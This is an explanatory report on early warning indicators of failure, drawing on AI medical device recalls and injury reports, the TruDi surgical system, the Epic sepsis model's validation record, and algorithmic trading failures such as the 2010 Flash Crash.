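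The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE, is the main record of problems with devices already on sale. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Makers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Makers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Makers normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

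Under FDA regulations, a correction or removal counts as a recall only when the product breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. Chen, Teng and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that makers start almost all recalls voluntarily. The FDA can order one in the rare cases where a firm refuses. The agency sorts recalls into three classes, from Class I for products that could well cause death or serious injury to Class III for products unlikely to harm anyone. Many recalls involve only a software update or a letter to hospitals, and the device stays in use.

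### Does a missing study predict a recall?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Recalls were also concentrated in the first year when each device was counted once, so the pattern is not due only to a few devices with many early recalls. Adjusted for time on sale, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years, so about 40% of the devices recalled within five years had a recall in the first.

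Lee and colleagues then used an odds ratio to compare devices with and without reported clinical validation. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happens divided by the number where it doesn't. For example, in the counts that Ren and colleagues published, makers had recalled 30 of the 398 devices with no reported study, which gives odds of 30 to 368, or 0.082. They had recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a study, which gives odds of 13 to 492, or 0.026. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.1. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages, which here is 7.5% to 2.6%, or 2.9.

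Lee and colleagues estimated a ratio of 2.8 for recalls among devices without validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The association with recalls was stronger for devices from publicly traded companies, at 5.9, but with only 60 recalled devices, the interval was wide, from 2.4 to 14.6.

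Ren and colleagues instead compared how quickly devices were recalled, using a hazard ratio. This compares the rates at which two groups suffer an event, counting at each moment only those that have not suffered it yet. It suits recalls because a device cleared in 2015 has had nine years in which to be recalled, while one cleared in mid-2024 has had a few weeks. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and half of the recalls fell between 263 and 1,092 days. Where the documents left it unclear whether a clinical study existed, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning that recalls occurred at a 39% higher rate than for devices with a study. But the 95% credible interval, the range in which the model places 95% of the probability, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk of recall to one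 three and a half times as high.

Ren and colleagues estimated the chance that a typical product, a radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports, would be recalled within a year. The estimate was 3.7% if the device had a clinical study, 4.9% if it definitely had none and 5.4% if the documents were unclear.

Ren and colleagues describe missing study information as one of the most significant factors in their model, but their standard is lenient. They count an association as evidence of increased risk when the model gives at least an 80% probability that the hazard ratio is above 1. The estimate for missing information would not meet the stricter standard of a 95% interval that excludes 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 97.5%.

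The raw odds ratio in Ren and colleagues' data is 3.1, slightly higher than Lee and colleagues' figure, so most of the gap between the two papers comes from the statistical model. Ren and colleagues had more than 30 candidate variables and only 43 recalls. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they assumed that most variables don't matter and used a method that pulls weak estimates towards no effect. That is sensible with so little data, but it makes their estimate of 1.39 cautious.

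They also accounted for whether the product included hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the standalone programs. The hazard ratio for hardware was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). If companies that sell scanners publish clinical studies less often than companies that sell only software, hardware explains part of the 2.8.

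Ren and colleagues probably went too far in also adjusting for problems reported after launch, such as doctors using the device in ways its maker had not expected. If skipping a clinical study leaves such problems undiscovered, and they then lead to a recall, comparing devices with the same reported problems would remove part of the missing study's effect.

Li and colleagues provide a third test, which measures the time until a device's first adverse event report. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to read 1,227 FDA summaries and 1,841 reports. Devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had a hazard ratio of 0.43 (interval 0.24 to 0.75), which means the hazard was about 2.3 times as high for devices whose summaries did not. GPT-4.1 agreed with human readers on clinical testing only 81% of the time, but random errors like these usually make an association look weaker than it is.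 Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because the underlying reports are incomplete.

All three results point the same way, so a missing study probably helps predict later problems. But they don't show that requiring a study would prevent those problems, because companies that run studies may also write better software and train their customers more carefully.

A stronger sign in the same analysis is the record of a device's predicate, the earlier device it was compared with to gain clearance. If the predicate already had adverse event reports, the hazard ratio for the new device was 9.19 (4.70 to 18.00), and if the predicate had been recalled, it was 6.49. Anyone can look up the predicate on the day the FDA clears a device, so this sign is available as early as a missing study. But successive devices often come from one company, which may sell many units and report faults conscientiously,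 so some of the ninefold difference may reflect the company rather than flaws its products share.

### What a recall measures

Recalls of AI devices are often about something other than the AI. In one case, lubricating grease could have caused dots on MRI images of the head. In others, a probe handle could crack or a label lacked a precaution. Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by root cause and found that 46% concerned software, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices in general. In another 23%, the firm was still investigating the cause. A software fault may not be in the part that learned from data. For example, one program could bring up a different patient's scan when a doctor compared images.

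A recall also depends on someone using the device and noticing a fault, which is the most likely reason for the high odds ratio for public companies. They made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of recall events and nearly 99% of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these firms to launch faster, which may be true. But a large firm that sells a scanner to thousands of hospitals will also hear about more faults than a start-up with ten customers. The study has no figures on use, so we can't separate the two explanations from its data.

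Some faults never become recalls. Makers of standalone software can often fix a fault overnight with an update, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that nobody labelled as recalls. That may be part of why the recall rate is so much lower for pure software. Errors that show up only across many patients are even harder to catch. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that reports an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 of them are ill. The program greatly overstates the risk, but no single result is a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. The extra biopsies that followed mammography CAD were harm of this kind, and finding them took a comparison of hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

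A recall is evidence that a maker found a fault and acted on it. A careful firm may recall a product with a minor defect while a careless firm fails to recall one with a serious defect, so an indicator that predicts recalls could partly be predicting how diligent the maker is.

### What injury reports contain

Adverse event reports are a more direct sign of harm than recalls, but many are hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports, filed from 2010 to 2023, to AI devices. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose meter that works with a phone accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. Babic and colleagues say this doesn't mean the two products are unsafe, since their makers may be diligent about reporting. Many of Dario's malfunction reports resulted from user error, such as using an expired test strip. A hospital monitoring platform had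 only two reports, but both involved failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. For medical devices in general, 22% of reports lacked the date and 43% lacked the reporter's status.

The categories can also be misleading. The database held two deaths linked to AI devices, both of users of the Dario meter, but according to the reports the device was not involved in either. Li and colleagues found the opposite error, a death that the maker had filed as an injury. The patient, who had suffered a stroke and couldn't understand the staff, stopped breathing during an MRI scan. According to the report, the position of the surveillance camera had made it impossible to detect her distress.

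Researchers have had little success identifying which reports describe problems caused by AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged about 25% to be possibly related to AI, and another 34.5% had too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an earlier analysis of 266 events, in which 82% involved problems getting data into the system and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. About 16% of the events harmed a patient, and mistakes in how people used the device were more common among these.

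The largest gap in the evidence is that the FDA's database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Insurance claims allow a crude estimate for HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis, the program that dominates the billing data. It had 101 reports in the database by the end of 2023 and about 67,000 claims by the middle of that year, or one or two reports per thousand claims. This rate is uncertain because the claims cover only some insurers and a single scan can generate more than one claim.

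### The TruDi sinus surgery system

Sinus surgeons work millimetres from the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software, which identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

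Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compares FDA records from before and after AI was added to the system. In about three years on the market without AI, the system drew seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases the system had allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

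Both stroke patients have sued in Texas over their operations, in June 2022 and May 2023, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them claims that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

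Integra is right about what a single report can establish. The rise in the total is harder to dismiss, though figures on how often surgeons used TruDi are missing. Reports rose from eight in three years, just under three a year, to 100 in about four years, or 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. For the rate per operation to have stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use TruDi about nine times as often after 2021. Use of a young product could grow that much, but this would need evidence, which sales records could provide.

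The injuries alone are weaker evidence. If surgeons did the same number of operations each year before and after, a split as lopsided as one injury to ten would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the number of operations doubled, that chance would be about 15%. These calculations treat each report as a separate event, but the FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

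It is also unclear how many operations used the AI features, because surgeons may not have switched them on every time and the reports are a poor guide to when they did. Leaks of cerebrospinal fluid and injuries to the carotid artery are known, rare complications of sinus surgery even without a navigation system, so a fair comparison would need to include how often they happen with rival products. The same surgeon performed both operations behind the lawsuits. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent, and in one of the suits the patient's lawyers say he had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reporting may have changed too, since lawsuits draw attention to a product and a new owner may file reports more thoroughly than the old one.

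In Li and colleagues' study, devices with major software or algorithm changes had their first report somewhat sooner than others (hazard ratio 1.52), but the interval (0.86 to 2.70) includes no difference. For hardware changes, the ratio was 2.54 (1.60 to 4.10). Adding AI is therefore not a reliable sign of trouble by itself, but a ninefold jump in reports afterward is a good reason for the FDA to ask the company how many operations the device was used in.

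### Fewer reviewers for more devices

Reuters reports that the FDA has fewer people qualified to scrutinize AI devices. About four years earlier, the agency had begun to recruit more AI scientists, many of them for its Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability. These scientists tried to break the models that companies submitted, tested them in varied clinical situations and checked whether performance declined over time. The division had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. Then the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign began, and about 15 of them left or lost their jobs. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled.

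One simple indicator of this is the number of authorised devices per specialist. In August 2024 the FDA's list had 950 AI devices, or about 24 for each of the 40 scientists the unit would have at its peak. The list now has 1,357 devices and the unit has about 25 scientists left, which makes about 54 devices each. The ratio is crude, because other FDA staff also review devices and most devices on the list need no attention in a given year. Software may also make up for some of the lost staff. Li and colleagues finished in days analyses that had previously taken months or years, and the FDA has started to explore language models for its own reviews.

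Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told Reuters that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and continues to recruit experts in the field. The agency has been slow to update those standards. In 2023 it drafted three guidance documents on 510(k), including one on when makers should supply clinical data, but it had not finalized them by August 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Recalls have also been slow to close. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when they finished, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

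The loss of reviewers is a sign of weaker oversight, and it should come well before any effect on patients. If the cuts let through devices that the agency would once have stopped, the recalls would take time to appear. The median time from authorisation to recall is 458 days, so half of the recalls among devices cleared in June 2025 would still be to come in September 2026. Nobody will be able to compare recall rates before and after the cuts with any confidence until 2027 at the earliest. There is also no record of earlier cuts to test this indicator against.

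### How well the signs score

Ren and colleagues published enough counts to score several signs using the method in the opening section. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, a base rate of 4.8%.

| Sign | Devices flagged | Of these, recalled | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 398 | 30 | 7.5% | 70% | 43% |
| Device includes hardware | 239 | 29 | 12% | 67% | 24% |
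| Report in the FDA's database | 52 | 14 | 27% | 33% | 4% |
| Safety notice in Europe | 41 | 15 | 37% | 35% | 3% |
| Either a report or a notice | 77 | 21 | 27% | 49% | 7% |

Flagging devices that lack a study catches most of those later recalled, but also 43% of the others. Of the 398 devices flagged, one in 13 was recalled. Flagging devices that include hardware works better, catching about the same share of recalled devices with far fewer false alarms. Whether a device includes hardware has nothing to do with how well its AI was tested, so this result is a further reason to doubt that recalls are a good measure of AI failures. Having a study also did not guarantee quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a study had public details of its design.

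Injury reports and European notices have much higher positive predictive value, but they miss more than half of the recalled devices. A separate analysis of 691 devices found the same pattern. Makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse event reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without them (4%).

One of the strongest results in the paper also comes from the European notices. Devices that appeared only in the European records had a hazard ratio of 4.28, with an interval from 1.01 to 13.10. But these notices are letters, required by European law, in which makers tell customers that they are correcting a fault. A notice in Germany and a recall in the United States can record the same decision, and *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a page by the consultancy Hardian Health, treats American recalls as roughly equivalent to European corrective actions. It is therefore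 unsurprising that the notices predict recalls well.

Ren and colleagues also recorded only whether each device had a report or notice, and did not require it to come before the recall. A recall can prompt users to report faults they had ignored, so the high scores in the lower rows of the table may partly reflect reports made after the recall. The study's forecasts have the same weakness and wide margins of error. For a device with no clinical study and a European notice about how people were using it, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 49%, but the interval runs from 10% to 98%.

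An outsider could see that a study was missing at about the time of clearance, when the FDA publishes its summary. The typical recall came 15 months later, and a quarter came within nine months, which leaves little time to organise a study after launch. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the study by Lee and colleagues, told MedTech Dive that clearances could lapse after five years if a device still had no public clinical data or other proof that it works. That would catch products that remained unvalidated, but most recalls in these data would have happened by then.

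TruDi's lead time is harder to work out. The first stroke came within a year of the software change, and Reuters gives only totals for the whole period, so there may have been few reports by then. The second stroke came 11 months later. If reports had started to rise by that point, a running count could have given the FDA or a hospital some warning. Reuters published its comparison more than two and a half years after that, and in the meantime anyone could have made the same count from public records.

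By the end of 2023, a rule that flagged every AI product with at least 100 reports would also have picked out the Dario glucose meter, the bioMérieux microbe system and HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis. The FDA's database is not enough to determine whether those would have been false alarms.

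## The Epic sepsis model and hospitals that deploy without local tests

Many of the prediction tools that come with hospitals' electronic record systems never went through the FDA, so they have no clearance summary for researchers to check and rarely show up in recall records. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone independent of Epic had published a test of it.

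### A score inside the patient's record

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It kills more than 350,000 Americans a year, according to STAT's May 2026 news report *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Patients do better with early treatment, but the first signs, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other conditions.

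Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use. Its sepsis model uses the age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures in a patient's record to estimate the probability, scored from 0 to 100, that the patient will develop sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up these items using fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. The software alerts a nurse or doctor when a patient's score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

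Epic could sell the model without FDA clearance because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A sepsis score arguably met all four, since it used data from the chart and left the decision to the doctor. The FDA did not clearly reject that reading until 2022.

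By then the model was widely used. A Colorado hospital group licensed it in 2017, and by June 2021 Epic counted 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### What the tests found

In an early test, that Colorado group studied 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*). One of the authors worked for Epic. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score.

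That was a respectable result, but the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test. Doctors often order that test because they already suspect sepsis. The delay may be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

The first independent test came from the University of Michigan, whose hospital was already using the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. (MedCity News (2021) took this to mean that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, which is a different measure. A model that never raised an alert would have been right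 about 93% of these hospitalisations.)

At the hospital's alert threshold, the software raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the 843, so the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

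Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so some of its apparent accuracy came from decisions doctors had already made. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

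Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not tuned the model first and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC summarises performance at every threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since a model fitted to other hospitals' patients may well do better after adjustment.

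Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also argued in its defense that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Finding them is a benefit if staff can keep checking 38 patients for each one, but many could not. STAT reports that the software sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, pointing out that customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. This helped hospitals with the staff to check them, but not outside researchers or patients. In a letter to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the company added that two studies of the model had been published. One of them may have been the Colorado study, which was not independent.

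### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed criticisms that Epic had disputed a year earlier.

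Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the sites fairly, they set each threshold so the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and its typical warning came two to ten hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

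| Test | Version | Visits | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues, Colorado | 1 | 8,206 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

Colorado's 44% looks much better than the rest mainly because its researchers counted sepsis from billing codes and found it in 18% of hospitalisations. If they had found it in only 7%, the figure would have been about 21% with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate.

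The new version still has serious limits. Staff would have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest meant catching about 42% of the total. Doctors are usually assessing a patient closely in that first hour anyway. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

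The 2026 study's best evidence for local testing is the difference in alert thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. An earlier study of nine hospitals found that the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained the new version on their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that step.

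### How many hospitals test

Researchers led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. So roughly a quarter of all American hospitals, about 1,500, were using predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test.

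Testing for bias means checking whether a model works worse for some groups of patients. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* gives the example of a widely used tool that estimated patients' needs from the past cost of their care. Black patients tend to spend less on care because they have less access to it, so the tool greatly underestimated how ill they were.

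*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief from ASTP, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, and most monitored them after launch. If the two surveys are comparable, the share of these hospitals testing for bias rose from 44% to more than half within a year. But fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models.

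Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system or had built the model themselves. The least testing therefore happens at poorer, independent hospitals that use whatever their record vendor supplies, which is how the Epic model spread. ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals have also been slower to adopt predictive AI, so fewer of their patients are exposed to it for now. If these hospitals catch up without adding staff to run tests, a smaller share of the hospitals using predictive AI will test it.

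Hospitals were also less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses in 2024.

Even the reported testing may be shallow, since a hospital with 20 models could truthfully answer yes after checking only one. A test done in good faith can also make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately, which is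 closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. The share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%.

A thorough test looks more like the one at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital group that was considering replacing its rule-based sepsis alerts with Epic's score. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates the choice using the group's records of 85,160 patient visits and accounts for the limited number of alerts staff can respond to. Under that limit, a model with a higher AUC can produce worse results than one with a lower AUC. Few hospitals could do this kind of analysis themselves.

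### Rules for decision-support software

The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 narrowed the exemption for decision-support software and included programs that alert staff to sepsis among its examples of medical devices. Hospitals kept using alerts the agency had not cleared. Before any sepsis product had clearance, no hospital publicly turned its alerts off because of the new guidance, and there was no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for keeping them.

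The FDA did not authorise an AI sepsis tool until 2024. That tool, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, uses 22 measurements to estimate a patient's risk over the next 24 hours. The agency cleared another, from Bayesian Health, on April 30, 2026, nearly 14 months after the company applied, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental move towards deregulation, while Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* points out that the FDA loosened positions it had firmly defended a year earlier. Both are right, depending on the software. A sepsis alarm is still a device, because staff in an emergency have no time to review the reasons behind it. The rules are looser for longer-term predictions. The FDA does not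 intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the program predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. For long-term predictions, a hospital's own test may be the only one done outside the company.

AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are in a similar position. The law firm Frier Levitt observes that the revised guidance does not directly address them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year, though these figures cover more than note-taking. Errors in notes could spread to other software, since at least one research team is using language models to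 search notes for signs of sepsis.

Other bodies have filled only part of the gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor their AI tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially. A federal rule in force since January 2025 requires makers of certified health record software to show customers how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply, but in December 2025 the office that issued the rule proposed removing that requirement.

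### Counting hospitals against tests

The Epic case suggests an indicator, the number of hospitals using a tool divided by the number of published independent tests of it. A test is independent if nobody from the company that sells the tool took part. If a tool has no such tests, the ratio can't be calculated, and the number of hospitals using it is itself the warning sign.

An outsider could have noticed the shortage of tests in February 2019, when the Colorado study appeared with an Epic employee as a coauthor. That was 28 months before the Michigan results and about three and a half years before the FDA's guidance. The number of hospitals using the model was harder to find because Epic held the customer list, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model could have asked Epic.

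The lead time before harm is unknown, because none of these studies established whether any patient died because of a missed or ignored alert. False alarms began as soon as a hospital switched the model on. The Michigan team published its results 20 months after the last patient in its study, so a hospital relying on someone else's test would have had a long wait.

The second version showed the same sign but turned out much better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and the main independent evidence was a single study in emergency care. The ratio of use to independent evidence was probably worse than the first version's had been in 2021. Yet the four-system study found that the second version separated patients well after local training, so flagging it would have been at least partly a false alarm.

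The ratio can also improve while the tool still performs poorly. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. By then, researchers had published at least four independent tests of it, or about one for every 25 organisations. Wong, Currey and colleagues count all four among the studies that found it performed poorly.

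## Algorithmic trading: the 2010 Flash Crash, Knight Capital and Citigroup

Problems with a faulty trading program usually appear within minutes, as unexplained price jumps or losses at the firm, whereas a hospital can use a weak sepsis model for years before anyone measures its performance. Trading records are also much better than medical ones. Exchanges log every order to a fraction of a second and count every share, so researchers know the exposure. Early warnings should therefore have a better chance of working in trading than in other fields.

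In algorithmic trading, a program decides some details of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Much of this is routine. For example, a pension fund that wants to sell a million shares without driving down the price can use a program to split the order into small pieces and sell them over the day. In high-frequency trading, firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. Many of them are market makers, which constantly offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. High-frequency firms made up about 2% of the firms trading in US markets but over 70% of share volume from 2009, according to *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012). The programs behind the failures of 2010, 2012 and 2022 followed rules that people had written, and none had learned from data as today's AI does.

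### The crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, partly because of Greece's debt crisis. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later testified that the Dow Jones index was down about 1.5% by 2:00 p.m. Within the next hour it fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and then recovered most of the loss.

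The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings on September 30, 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). They traced the crash to a fund that began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

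That setting was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency firms bought the first contracts, then tried to sell them, mostly to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%. In one 14-second period soon afterwards, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

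The disruption then spread to individual shares. Many market makers had stopped quoting, so some sell orders were filled at the only bids left, which could be as low as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, but left trades that were 50% away in place. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities, and the final report put the number above 300.

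The CME disputed the emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is a weak defence, since the program was designed to stay at 9% however frantic the trading became. But the size of the sale alone was not a warning. The joint report found that the same fund had sold a similar amount in one day within the previous year without causing a crash. That sale took more than five hours, because people handled part of it, while the one on May 6 took about 20 minutes.

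The official account was also incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' house, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on May 6. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

### VPIN: a formula for one-sided trading

The best-known attempt to build an alarm for such events is VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading. The Cornell economists David Easley and Maureen O'Hara invented it with Marcos López de Prado, who ran high-frequency futures trading at the investment firm Tudor. They applied for a patent on it and disclosed a financial interest.

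A market maker loses money when the people it trades with know something it doesn't. If nearly everyone is selling, it ends up holding contracts that are losing value, and it may stop quoting altogether. Easley and colleagues call such trading "toxic". Their starting point is an older model of the share of orders that come from informed traders:

PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε).

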